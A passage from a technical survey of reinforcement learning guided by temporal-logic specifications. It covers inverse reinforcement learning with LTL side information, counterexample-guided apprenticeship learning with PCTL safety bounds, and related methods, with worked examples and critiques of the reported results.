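On the tasks whose automata have 1,072 states, SemLTL built only about seven states per run. It had no advantage over DeepLTL on small tasks, so the gain comes from handling larger formulas.

Tasks with several stages also require planning ahead. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), using a simulated robot in an area where all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. Their system, StructLTL, describes each stage with a short logical formula, such as "carrying a crate and not in region C", and lets the policy take later stages into account. On the three tasks that most needed foresight, it succeeded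 in 92% to 94% of runs, compared with 78% to 89% for DeepLTL and 49% to 65% for GenZ-LTL, which considers one stage at a time.

StructLTL could also handle new combinations of conditions. In a simulated warehouse, the agents trained on combinations of at most two conditions, then faced tasks requiring three at once. StructLTL succeeded 77% to 97% of the time across six such tasks, while DeepLTL's success rate fell to between 4% and 12% on three of them. During training, StructLTL receives +1 for completing a sequence of stages and −1 for breaking one of its conditions, but the evaluation measures how often the agent completes the task.

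The evaluation is weaker for tasks without an end. No finite run can show that a robot will keep visiting a goal forever, so both 2026 papers count visits to accepting states, over 1,000 steps for StructLTL. A higher count shows that the agent completes the required cycle faster, but not that it is more likely to satisfy the formula. A policy that completes the cycle often but sometimes fails permanently can outscore one that completes it slowly and never fails, as in Hahn and colleagues' example.

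## Adding a formula to inverse reinforcement learning, 2017

The methods in the previous section derive the agent's reward from the formula. In *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, Wen, Papusha and Topcu instead inferred the reward from demonstrations and used the formula to correct it. They saw two weaknesses in learning from demonstrations alone. A policy can match the demonstrations closely and still conflict with a requirement that the demonstrations leave implicit. Nothing guarantees how well the policy will do the task where there are no demonstrations, either.

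For example, suppose every demonstration follows a road far from a ditch. The demonstrations show that the driver likes the road, but the driver never has to choose whether to avoid the ditch. An agent that starts next to the ditch has to extrapolate, and many rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well would lead it into the ditch.

People learning to drive avoid this problem because they learn the rules of the road as well as copying other drivers. Wen (2019) uses this comparison to motivate giving an agent both rules and demonstrations in *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2017 work.

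### Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning

The starting point was maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for the reward under which the observed actions are most probable. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues developed it in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011) to sort demonstrations by the goals behind them.

The designer first chooses some features, which are numerical facts about a state and an action, such as "this move enters a puddle". The reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ·f(s, a), and the method has to find the weights θ. Any set of weights gives a policy through two equations:

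Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′), summed over s′ and a′

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summed over all actions b

The second equation is the softmax policy, which is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1. Q here is the expected return if the agent keeps following this same imperfect policy, rather than the best return available. The method then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is the sum of −log π(a | s) over every state-action pair in them.

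Zero reward no longer explains every demonstration well, because it makes all actions equally likely. With four directions to choose from, even a path of four moves has a probability of only 1/256. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave their method a single path through a five-by-five grid with puddles. It inferred a high reward for the goal and a lower reward for puddles than for dry ground, and under this reward the path had a probability of 0.166. The path was one of many shortest routes to the goal, so it could have missed the puddles by chance, but it is more probable if the demonstrator meant to avoid them.

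The method also did well against six alternatives in a 16-by-16 grid where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. With 30 or more demonstrations, its policies earned the most reward.

Perfectly consistent demonstrators cause a different problem, because no finite weight fits their choices best. If someone always picks an action with feature value 1 over one with value 0, the softmax probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + e^−θ), where θ is the feature's weight. This probability is 0.73 at θ = 1 and 0.993 at θ = 5, and it keeps rising as θ grows. Wen and colleagues note that a penalty on large weights may therefore be necessary.

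### A problem with averaging

The Q equation averages over the agent's own future choices, so improving a bad option can lower the expected value of a later choice. For example, if a later choice offers rewards of −3 and 0, a softmax agent takes the bad option with probability 0.047, and the choice is worth −0.14 on average. If the bad option improves to −2, the agent takes it with probability 0.12, and the average falls to −0.24.

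The negative log-likelihood is not always convex in the weights, although Wen and colleagues state that it is. Convexity would mean that gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. In one counterexample, the first move offers four actions. Three end the run with no reward, and the fourth leads to a choice between rewards of θ and 0. For a demonstration that takes the fourth action and then the reward of 0, the second derivative of the negative log-likelihood at θ = 0 is about −0.05 when γ = 0.9, whereas a convex function never has a negative second derivative.

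A closely related model does have the property. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) assume that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. They prove that, under this assumption and with linear rewards, any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum. Their policies also have a softmax form, but the value of a future choice includes the bonus, so improving an option can never lower that value.

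One set of weights may not determine one policy. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues left open whether repeatedly applying the averaging equation converges over an infinite horizon. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, found a two-state MDP in which the equation has two solutions at β = 16.55. Fixing β at 1 doesn't rule this out, since multiplying all the rewards by 16.55 has the same effect as raising β to 16.55. None of this shows that the 2017 results are wrong, but there is no guarantee that the learned weights are the best ones or that they define a single policy.

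### Putting the formula into the objective

The method uses the formula in two places. First, the learner builds the automaton and the product MDP, then runs the automaton along each demonstration to translate it into the product. The demonstrator doesn't need to know about the automaton. With the translated demonstrations, the learner can infer different actions for the same cell before and after a sub-goal.

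Second, the learner minimises a new objective:

(negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations) − w · (sum of V over the starting states)

V is the satisfaction probability of the softmax policy that the weights produce, and w sets how much V counts. The paper allows any smooth function that does not decrease as the satisfaction probabilities rise, and its experiment uses their sum. The sum covers every starting state, including those where no demonstration begins, so learning depends on how the policy would behave across the whole map.

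The weights affect V only through the policy, and gradient descent has to trace that effect backwards. The calculation has three steps for each feature i:

- Find how much Q(s, a) changes with the weight on feature i. With the policy held fixed, the answer is the discounted total of feature i that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Call it D(s, a).
- Find how the policy changes. The derivative of π(a | s) is π(a | s) times the difference between D(s, a) and the policy's average of D over all actions in s. An action becomes more likely if it leads to more of the feature than the average action does.
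- Find how V changes. The derivative of V(s, q) is a sum over actions and next states, with two parts. One is the derivative of V at the next state, weighted by the probability of getting there. The other is V at the next state, weighted by the change in that probability.

D and the derivative of V solve linear equations similar to the one for V. A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so changing the weights does not change which states allow success.

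Holding the policy fixed in the first step is an approximation. In the example above, it predicts that improving the bad option from −3 to −2 will raise the average, when in fact the average falls. (In Wen's thesis, the printed equation for the third step also leaves the policy's probabilities out of the average over actions. The equation for the second step includes them, so this may be a misprint.)

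A single junction illustrates the effect of the added term. Suppose no demonstration reaches the junction or depends on what happens there. One path leads safely to the goal, while the other is identical except that it crosses a red cell, which violates the formula and reduces the reward by θ. The policy takes the safe path with probability V = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The likelihood of the demonstrations is the same for every θ, so ordinary IRL gives no basis for penalising red. But V increases with θ at a rate of V(1 − V), which is 0.25 at θ = 0, so the added term pushes θ up for any positive w, though more weakly as V approaches 1.

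### The grid experiment

Wen and colleagues tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and has to visit two green cells in either order and then end at a yellow cell, without entering a red one. For an agent that starts on neither red nor yellow, the formula has three parts:

- (not red) U yellow
- (not yellow) U (F green1 and F green2)
- F yellow

The automaton has six states. Four record which green cells the agent has visited, and the other two are success and failure. All the demonstrations start from the same blue cell and complete the task, but they differ in which green cell they visit first. None enters the upper right corner of the grid.

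The second part of the formula does not by itself require the agent to visit the green cells before the yellow one. "F green1" is true from the start of any run that visits green1 at some point, even after yellow, so the "not yellow" condition has no effect. The order holds only because the agent cannot leave the yellow cell. On a map where it could, a run that visited yellow first and the green cells afterwards would satisfy the formula but not the intended task. The condition ((not yellow) U green1) and ((not yellow) U green2) enforces the order on any map.

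The reward has five features. One feature equals 1 for any move that appears in the demonstrations and 0 for any other. Three come from the automaton's transitions: the probability that a move completes the task, the probability that it makes progress on the green cells, and minus the probability that it enters red. The last feature is −1 for every step before success.

Software can generate features from transitions, but someone still has to choose which transitions to group. The progress feature, as the paper lists it, covers arriving at "green2 visited" and at "both visited", but not at "green1 visited". An agent therefore collects the progress reward twice if it visits green2 first but only once if it visits green1 first, although the formula treats the two orders alike.

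The experiment compares three learners. The first learns in the original MDP without the formula. It can't use the automaton's features, so it uses the probabilities of reaching the yellow cell and of reaching a green cell in place of two of them. The second learns in the product MDP but fits only the demonstrations. The third uses the product MDP and the new objective, with w = 0.01. The table gives the learned weights and the satisfaction probabilities.

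| | No formula | Automaton only | Automaton and new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight: move appears in demonstrations | 8.52 | 9.61 | 10.20 |
| Weight: completing the task (no formula: reaching yellow) | 4.27 | 2.31 | 1.89 |
| Weight: progress on green cells (no formula: reaching green) | −0.04 | 2.74 | 3.96 |
| Weight: avoiding red | −0.82 | −0.01 | 8.19 |
| Weight: penalty per step | 3.73 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
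| Satisfaction probability, worst starting cell | 0.0000000069 | 0.430 | 0.962 |
| Satisfaction probability, average | 0.304 | 0.954 | 0.999 |

Without the formula, the learner inferred that green cells have almost no value and that entering red is slightly good. Its reward mostly encourages copying the demonstrations, with a weight of 8.52 that makes a demonstrated move about 5,000 times as likely as any other, other things being equal. This works in the lower right of the grid, where the agent can easily pick up a demonstrated path, but fails in the upper middle, where there are few to follow. Wen and colleagues call this overfitting. The agent also has no memory of which green cells it has visited, so it can't take that into account when planning its route.

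The automaton alone raised the average from 0.304 to 0.954. The features changed along with the memory, so part of this gain may come from them. The weight on avoiding red stayed near zero. The agent still had some reason to avoid red, because entering it made the reward for completing the task unreachable, but in the upper right corner this was not enough.

The last two learners can be compared more directly because they share the same product MDP, features and demonstrations. Adding the satisfaction probability to the objective raised the weight on avoiding red from about zero to 8.19. It also raised the probability of satisfying the specification from the worst starting cell from 0.430 to 0.962.

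Wen and colleagues say the method provides formal guarantees. If the model of the grid is right, the satisfaction probabilities are exact for the finished policy, but the method does not guarantee any particular probability beforehand. It trades satisfaction against fit to the demonstrations, and the same w could produce a much lower minimum probability on another map. A designer who needs 0.99 everywhere has to check the result and perhaps try a larger w.

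### Why a small weight was enough

To see how w affects the results, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with values from 0.000001 to 0.1, running each three times. The satisfaction probabilities changed a good deal, while the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations stayed between about 11.5 and 12.1 for w from 0.0001 to 0.1. Wen and colleagues describe the average satisfaction probability as very sensitive to w, but it was already 0.954 without the added term and so could rise by at most 0.046, whereas the probability from the worst starting cell had far more room to improve.

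A value of 0.01 may seem too small to matter. The grid has 100 cells, so a sum over starting cells cannot exceed 100, and the whole added term cannot exceed 1. Between the last two learners, the average satisfaction probability rose by 0.045, which improves the objective by at most 0.045. If the optimiser found the true minimum, the fit to the demonstrations cannot have worsened by more than that, so the demonstrations remained at least 95% as likely as before. (The paper's text describes a sum over starting states, as assumed here. Its printed equation sums over all the states of the product, which would allow a larger loss of fit.)

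The large change in the weight on red therefore left the fit to the demonstrations almost unchanged. They barely constrained that weight, because the demonstrator never entered red and the feature for copying demonstrated moves already accounted for this. The formula supplied the missing constraint. A harder test would use demonstrations that conflict with the formula, such as those of a driver who regularly cuts across a corner of a red cell. The value of w would then matter much more, and later work compares this kind of weighting with other rules for resolving such conflicts.

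### Leaving out a clause

Wen and colleagues also trained a policy without the requirement to avoid red cells and scored it with the full formula. Overall, it did only slightly worse than the policy trained with the full formula. From most starting cells, it kept away from red, which it had learned to do from the demonstrations. Close to red cells, it could do significantly worse, for example at row 7, column 5.

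The demonstrations could fill this gap because avoiding red requires no extra memory. Scoring a run requires a record of whether the agent has ever entered red, but the agent can choose its moves without one. It only has to know which of its next moves lead into red, and once it has entered red, nothing it does can make the run a success. A penalty on moves into red is therefore enough, and the reward still had a feature for it.

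Suppose instead that the designer in the earlier key-and-door example forgets a sub-goal, the key, and gives the formula (not pit) U door. Its automaton has no state for "has key", so no reward on this product can make the robot go left from the middle cell on the first visit and right on the next. Without that memory, the robot's best probability of success is 0.354 instead of 0.729.

More demonstrations would not help, because they would not change what the policy can take into account. Wen gives the example of dialling a phone number, where the next digit depends on how many digits one has already dialled, not on the last digit. The designer must therefore get the stages of the task right, though the demonstrations can sometimes supply a prohibition the designer left out.

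### Larger maps and new ones

One small grid is limited evidence, and the method would be harder to apply elsewhere. It solves equations over the whole product at every training step, and it needs the exact transition probabilities and the label of every cell.

Lennon (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)*, describes how the US Army Research Laboratory and its partners tried to use the method for a simulated ground robot. Their map of the Camp Lejeune military base might require a grid of 250 by 250 cells, 625 times as many as in the original experiment. The robot had no ready-made map, so the researchers drove it around the area and extracted a grid from what its cameras had classified as road, grass and so on. They could train the robot to prefer road to grass while avoiding no-go areas given in the specification, but the behaviour it learned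 from demonstrations was "not reliable". Lennon could not tell whether this was because the terrain labels were uncertain and could change as the robot moved, or because of a more fundamental failure to apply what it learned in one region to another.

Transfer is a problem even on small maps. The 2017 method produces a policy for one environment, and the feature with the largest weight in all three cases marks specific moves on one grid, so it is meaningless on a new map.

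Wen's thesis describes a follow-up in which a neural network replaces the handmade features and computes the reward from the colours of the nine cells around the agent, the automaton's state and the action. The agent had to reach three objects in a fixed order without touching an obstacle. After training on 100 demonstrations in one grid, the learner received new grids with the objects and obstacles in random places and used the learned reward to compute a new policy for each. These policies satisfied the specification with probability close to 1. A network that had access to the same automaton but copied the demonstrator's actions did well in the training grid and poorly in the new ones. A learner without the automaton did poorly in all the grids.

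The follow-up also repeated the test with a specification that left out the clause about obstacles. Performance fell, especially when there were few demonstrations. The test conditions were favourable in that the demonstrations came from a softmax policy for a reward the researchers had designed, so the demonstrator behaved exactly as the method assumes, though human demonstrators may not.

### What the learned reward means

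In ordinary IRL, the reward is an estimate of what the demonstrator wants, but this is not quite true with the added term. The last two learners in the grid experiment had the same demonstrations, yet one inferred a weight of −0.01 on avoiding red and the other inferred 8.19. The second weight is how strong the penalty had to be for a softmax policy on that grid to satisfy the formula reliably. It is very little evidence of how strongly the demonstrator disliked red, so it is a poor basis for predicting what that person would do elsewhere.

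This does not matter if the goal is only a policy that works, but in that case the demonstrations may not be needed. When the transition probabilities and the formula are both known, a model checker can find a policy with the highest possible satisfaction probability without them. A score of 0.999 therefore shows that the formula improved IRL, but not that IRL improved on planning from the formula alone. Demonstrations could still help by conveying preferences that the formula omits, such as which of two safe routes to take, or by making up for clauses missing from the specification. The grid experiment tests the case of missing clauses directly, but its only measure of how well preferences are learned is the likelihood of the demonstrations themselves.

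In the follow-up in Wen's thesis, the reward is fitted to the demonstrations alone, while the automaton supplies memory and the formula is used to score the finished policy. The reward can still serve as an estimate of the demonstrator's preferences, but nothing in training corrects the policy where there are too few demonstrations.

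## Correcting an inferred reward with a model checker, 2018

Demonstrations rarely include failures, so even thousands of them can mislead a learner. Zhou and Li (2018) give an example in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*. A robot on an eight-by-eight grid starts in the upper left corner and has to reach the lower right. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, but with probability 0.2 it moves at random instead. Some cells are unsafe.

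The expert follows the optimal policy for the true reward and enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%. The learner receives 10,000 demonstrations by this expert, none of which enters an unsafe cell. The policy it learns from them enters one with probability 82.6%.

Ten thousand random runs of the expert's policy would include about 2,500 failures, so these demonstrations were almost certainly selected from the successful runs. Real demonstrations are often selected too. Zhou and Li point out that people tend to demonstrate successes, because a failure such as a car crash can do irreversible damage. In the grid, the learner inferred a high reward at the goal and roughly the same low reward everywhere else, with no penalty for the unsafe cells.

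### Matching the expert's features

Zhou and Li started from feature matching, which Abbeel and Ng proposed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) for tasks, such as driving, that people can do well but can't write down a reward for. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, θ·f(s), with each feature between 0 and 1. A policy's feature expectations, μ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature over a run, so the policy's expected return is θ·μ.

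If the feature expectations of two policies are within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε under any reward whose weight vector has length 1 or less. The learner therefore doesn't need to find the true weights. It needs a policy whose μ is close to the expert's, μ_E, which it estimates from the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

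- Find the weights θ, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
- Stop if that margin is ε or less.
- Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward θ·f(s) and add it to the list.

Abbeel and Ng stress that this may never recover the expert's real reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a commentary on the method, treats the inferred reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies tried so far.

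A simplified grid shows how such a learner can overlook the unsafe cells. Suppose the only features are "at the goal" and "in an unsafe cell", and every move succeeds. The expert takes a safe route that reaches the goal in 16 steps and then stays there. A shortcut takes 14 steps but passes through unsafe cells at steps 7 and 8. With γ = 0.99, the expert's feature expectations are 85.1 for the goal and 0 for unsafe cells, and the shortcut's are 86.9 and 1.85.

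Suppose the learner's first policy is to stay in the starting cell, which scores 0 on both features. The expert differs from this policy only in time spent at the goal, so the learner puts all the weight on the goal. The best policy for that reward is the shortcut. The shortcut's distance from the expert is about 2.5, below the ε of 10 that Zhou and Li used in their experiments, so the learner would stop there with a policy that enters the unsafe cells every time.

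More demonstrations would not help. Abbeel and Ng proved how many are enough to learn a policy whose return is close to the expert's. For the four features in Zhou and Li's grid, with ε = 10 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4,100. But the theorem guarantees only the return. A step in an unsafe cell changes each feature total by at most 1, so a policy can satisfy the guarantee and still enter unsafe cells in most runs. Abbeel and Ng suggested that the designer examine the policies by hand and pick an acceptable one. Zhou and Li instead used a model checker and fed its results back into the learning.

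### A logic with probability bounds

Zhou and Li state the safety requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced in 1994. For the grid, the requirement is

P≤p* [true U≤64 unsafe]

U≤64 is "until" with a deadline, so the part in brackets means that the robot enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps. According to *The P operator*, a page in the manual for the model checker PRISM, a formula with this operator is true in a state if the probability that a run from that state satisfies the bracketed part meets the operator's bound. Here p* is the highest acceptable probability of failure, which corresponds to a satisfaction threshold of λ = 1 − p*.

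A PCTL formula includes the probability bound and is true or false of a state, whereas an LTL formula is true or false of a single run.

PCTL is also stricter about how temporal operators combine. Directly inside a P there can be only one, applied to statements about states. The taxi formula F (collected and F delivered) breaks this rule, because one F sits inside another. A second P makes it legal:

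P≥0.9 [F (collected and P≥0.9 [F delivered])]

However, this now means that, with probability at least 0.9, the taxi picks up the passenger in a state from which delivery has a probability of at least 0.9. The overall probability of delivery could therefore be as low as 0.81, rather than 0.9.

The product MDP avoids the problem because it reduces the whole LTL formula to reaching an accepting state, and PCTL can bound the probability of reaching one. Zhou and Li did not build a product MDP and considered only deterministic, memoryless policies. Such policies can be enough for avoiding unsafe states but could not do the key-and-door task.

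### Counterexamples made of many runs

When a policy breaks the bound, the learner needs examples of what went wrong, because a single figure such as 82.6% gives it too little information. One bad run is enough to refute a requirement like "never enter an unsafe cell", but not one like "enter an unsafe cell with probability at most 20%". *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) defines a counterexample to this kind of bound as a set of finite runs that all end in a bad state and whose probabilities add up to more than the bound.

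A common way to build the set is to list the bad runs from most to least probable, stopping once their total probability exceeds the bound. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, reduced this to finding shortest paths through a graph. They set the length of each transition to minus the logarithm of its probability, so the shortest path is the most probable run. The resulting set is the smallest possible counterexample and, among those of that size, has the highest total probability.

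The key-and-door robot, following its best policy, falls into the pit on its first move with probability 0.1, on its second with probability 0.09 and on its third with probability 0.081. If the bound is 0.15, the first two runs are enough for a counterexample, because their probabilities add up to 0.19. A bound of 0.25 requires all three, and a bound of 0.3 has no counterexample, since the total risk is 0.271. A looser bound can therefore require a longer list of runs, and Zhou and Li note that the listing can become slow when p* is large. They suggest using a smaller p* for this step, which keeps only the most probable failures.

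By 2016 other researchers had adapted IRL to learn from failed demonstrations as well as successful ones, but that requires someone to produce the failures. A model checker can find failures in the MDP, so nobody has to produce them on a real robot.

### The loop

Zhou and Li call their method counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL). It keeps a list of safe policies and a list of counterexamples. The first list starts with one policy already known to be safe, and the first policy to be checked comes from ordinary feature matching. The program then repeats these steps:

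1. PRISM computes the probability that the current policy enters an unsafe state.
2. If the policy meets the bound and is within ε of the expert, the program returns it. If it meets the bound but is further away, it joins the safe list.
3. If the policy breaks the bound, a tool called COMICS extracts a counterexample, and the program computes the feature expectations of the runs in it.
4. The learner finds new weights θ and computes the optimal policy for the new reward.

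In the last step, the learner looks for weights of length at most 1 that make this sum as large as possible:

k · θ·(μ_E − μ_safe) + (1 − k) · θ·(μ_safe′ − μ_cex)

The first term is the margin by which the expert beats the safe policies, and the second is the margin by which the safe policies beat the counterexamples. Each term uses whichever policies and counterexamples give the smallest margin, and the two terms may use different safe policies. At k = 1 the sum reduces to Abbeel and Ng's method. The other weight, 1 − k, works much like w in the 2017 method, except that the program adjusts it during learning.

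In the simplified grid, the counterexample is the shortcut up to where it enters an unsafe cell. Its feature expectations are 0 for the goal and 0.93 for unsafe cells. The safe list contains only the policy of staying put. The best weights are then proportional to 85.1k for the goal and −0.93(1 − k) for unsafe cells. At k = 0.5, the penalty for a step in an unsafe cell is only about 1% of the reward for a step at the goal, so the shortcut is still the best policy. The safe route becomes best once the penalty exceeds 93% of the goal reward. If k is halved after every failure, this happens after seven failures, at k = 1/128.

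The value of k that works depends on the map, so the program searches for it. The search starts with k = 1 and a lower limit of 0. After each failure, k moves part of the way towards the lower limit (halfway, in the experiments). After each success, the lower limit rises to the k that succeeded, and k returns to 1 so that the search again gives priority to the expert.

On the full grid, a bound of 20% produced a policy with a 19.0% risk, and a bound of 5% produced one with a 4.2% risk. Zhou and Li observe that the reward inferred under the 20% bound closely resembles the true one, with low values at the unsafe cells. The two cannot be equivalent, though, because the optimal policy for the true reward has a risk of 24.6%, which exceeds both bounds. As with the 2017 method, the corrected reward is a less accurate estimate of what the expert wants.

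The choice of features also helped. The four features in the grid measure how close the robot is to the cells with the highest and lowest true rewards, so choosing them required knowing where the worst cells were. If no feature distinguished unsafe cells from safe ones, the learner could not learn from a counterexample to penalise the unsafe ones.

### Why it stops, and what it guarantees

The program stops when it finds a safe policy within ε of the expert. It also stops if k is within a small distance σ of its lower limit and the policy still fails, in which case it returns the policy on the safe list that is closest to the expert.

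Zhou and Li prove that one of these must happen eventually. Every failure halves the distance between k and the lower limit, so with σ = 0.00001 the program can fail only about 17 times in a row before it either stops or finds a safe policy. Every success after a failure raises the lower limit by at least half of σ. The lower limit cannot go above 1, and once it reaches 1 the method becomes ordinary feature matching, which Abbeel and Ng had already shown to terminate.

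With these settings, the argument allows for 200,000 successes and more than three million rounds before the program stops. Zhou and Li set a limit of 50 rounds. A round took about 1.4 seconds on the 64-cell grid and nearly a minute on one with 4,096 cells.

The safety theorem requires only that the starting policy meet the bound. The method then returns a policy that also meets the bound and whose feature expectations are at least as close to the expert's as the starting policy's are. A safe starting policy is often easy to find. In the grid, for example, the robot can stay where it is. If none is obvious, a program can compute the policy with the lowest possible risk. If even that policy breaks the bound, no policy meets it.

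The proof is short because the method only returns a policy that has passed the check. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the counterexamples. The same theorem would hold for a program that proposed policies at random, kept those that passed and returned the closest one. In the worst case, CEGAL returns the starting policy, under which the robot never moves. Experiments are needed to show whether counterexamples lead to a more useful policy.

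### Cart-pole and mountain car

Zhou and Li tried the method on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A state is unsafe if the pole leans at least 20 degrees to one side while the cart is at least 0.3 units from the centre on the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations lasted the full 200 steps without entering an unsafe state. The method started from the safest possible policy, which lets the pole fall.

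| Policy | Risk of an unsafe state | Average steps (more is better) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching alone | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | – |
| CEGAL, bound 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| CEGAL, bound 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| CEGAL, bound 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| CEGAL, bound 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| CEGAL, bound 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| CEGAL, bound 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |

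Every policy met its bound and kept the pole up far longer than the safest policy did. With bounds from 30% to 10%, the policies kept it up for 18% to 28% fewer steps than feature matching alone, though Zhou and Li call the performance comparable. With a 5% bound, the policy kept it up for about half as many steps as feature matching alone.

The risk does not fall steadily with the bound. Tightening the bound from 25% to 20% nearly doubled the risk, from 9.3% to 17.2%. The policy found under the 10% bound also satisfies all the looser bounds, and it lasts at least as long as any policy found under them. The method therefore finds a policy that meets the bound, but not necessarily the best one. It would help a designer to run the method with several bounds and compare the results.

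Mountain car shows this more clearly. The car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach the top of the right-hand hill within 66 steps. The safety requirement is a speed limit near the left and right edges. All 2,000 demonstrations stayed within this limit and took 40 steps on average.

| Policy | Risk of breaking the speed limit | Average steps (fewer is better) | Rounds |
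|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching alone | 69.2% | 54 | 50 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | never reaches the top | – |
| CEGAL, bound 60% | 43.4% | 57 | 9 |
| CEGAL, bound 50% | 47.2% | 55 | 17 |
| CEGAL, bound 40% | 29.3% | 61 | 26 |
| CEGAL, bound 30% | 18.9% | 64 | 17 |
| CEGAL, bound 20% | 4.9% | never reaches the top | 40 |

Zhou and Li attribute the slower times to the agent becoming more conservative as the bound tightens. That is probably part of the reason, but it cannot explain the last row. The policy found under the 30% bound reaches the top with a risk of 18.9%, so it also satisfies the 20% bound. With the bound set to 20%, the method did not find this policy and returned one that never reaches the top.

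The guarantee is also weaker in these two tasks than in the grid, because Zhou and Li did not have the exact transition probabilities and built each MDP from sampled data. PRISM computed the risks in the tables from these models. If a model is wrong about how the cart or car moves, a policy that meets the bound in the model can exceed it in the simulator. The average steps come from 5,000 runs in the simulators. Those runs could also have been used to measure how often each policy entered an unsafe state, which would have tested the guarantee directly, but the paper does not report this.

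### Verifier feedback after CEGAL

Also in 2018, *Model, Data and Reward Repair* by Ghosh, Jha and colleagues proposed correcting an inferred reward in a single step. In their form of IRL, a run's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. To repair the reward, they multiply the probability of each run that violates the formula by e^−w, rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, and estimate a new reward from the result. For example, if 24.6% of runs violate the formula, w = 3 reduces this to 1.6%.

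The repair changes the probabilities of whole runs, including those that fail through bad luck, which no reward can prevent. For the key-and-door robot, a large enough w makes the calculated probability of failure arbitrarily small, but no policy can fail less than 27.1% of the time. The repaired model therefore needs another check, which Ghosh and colleagues include. If the model still fails, they try removing some of the training data and learning again.

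CEGAL's loop has had little direct follow-up. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022), a master's project, extended it to several agents that share an environment and tested it on a grid with two agents. Weichao Zhou, the first author of the 2018 paper, returned to the underlying problem in *PAGAR* (2023), but without a formula. *PAGAR* calls a reward aligned with a task if a policy's performance under the reward accurately indicates whether the policy succeeds at the task. It uses demonstrations as weak evidence about which rewards are aligned.

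A reward that passes the check in one environment may also fail in another. For this reason, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that IRL should handle safety explicitly instead of relying on a learned penalty for unsafe behaviour. In the simplified grid, the search stopped at a penalty of about 1.4 times the goal reward, which was enough because the safe route was only two steps longer than the shortcut. On a map where the safe route is ten steps longer, the penalty would have to be about 4.5 times the goal reward, so the same learned reward would send the robot back through the unsafe cells.

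Much of the later work with counterexamples corrects the policy directly and leaves the reward unchanged. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses them to build small simulations of situations in which an agent breaks its safety requirement, so that the agent can train there offline. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024), a counterexample is a starting state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state, and the aim is to remove such cases while keeping the return high. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes decision-tree policies on counterexamples that a verifier finds. On a version of mountain car with continuous actions, this made an unsafe policy safe in 53 of 60 runs.

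Correcting the policy removes the need to search for a penalty of the right size, but the correction applies only to that policy. A new policy trained on the same inferred reward can have the same fault.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a class of language-model training methods that first infer a reward from expert demonstrations and then train the model on the sum of that reward and a verifier's score for the final answer. The verifier scores individual answers instead of computing a probability for the whole policy, and its score does not change the inferred reward.

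## Imperfect demonstrations and limited observation, 2020 to 2022

In the grid experiments of 2017 and 2018, the demonstrations completed the task, and the learner could see everything the demonstrator saw. Real demonstrations often don't meet these conditions. A person steering a robot arm by remote control may wobble, forget a requirement or take a poor route, and may know things about the surroundings that the robot can't observe. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups used temporal formulas to compensate for such problems.

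### Changing a demonstrated movement

In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) let a person demonstrate a movement first and add requirements later. In one task, demonstrators steered a two-armed PR-2 robot to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The demonstrators often tipped the cup too early because they found the distance hard to judge. They then added a formula for "don't tip the cup until you are close to the container".

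The method does not infer a reward. A neural network takes the position of the robot's hand and of nearby objects, and outputs the parameters of a smooth movement. Training minimises

(distance from the demonstrated movement) + w · (violation of the formula)

The violation is zero if the movement satisfies the formula. For a comparison such as "height ≤ 0.75", it is the amount by which the height exceeds 0.75. "And" and "always" take the largest violation among their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the smallest. Smooth approximations of the largest and smallest values let gradient descent adjust the movement to reduce the violation.

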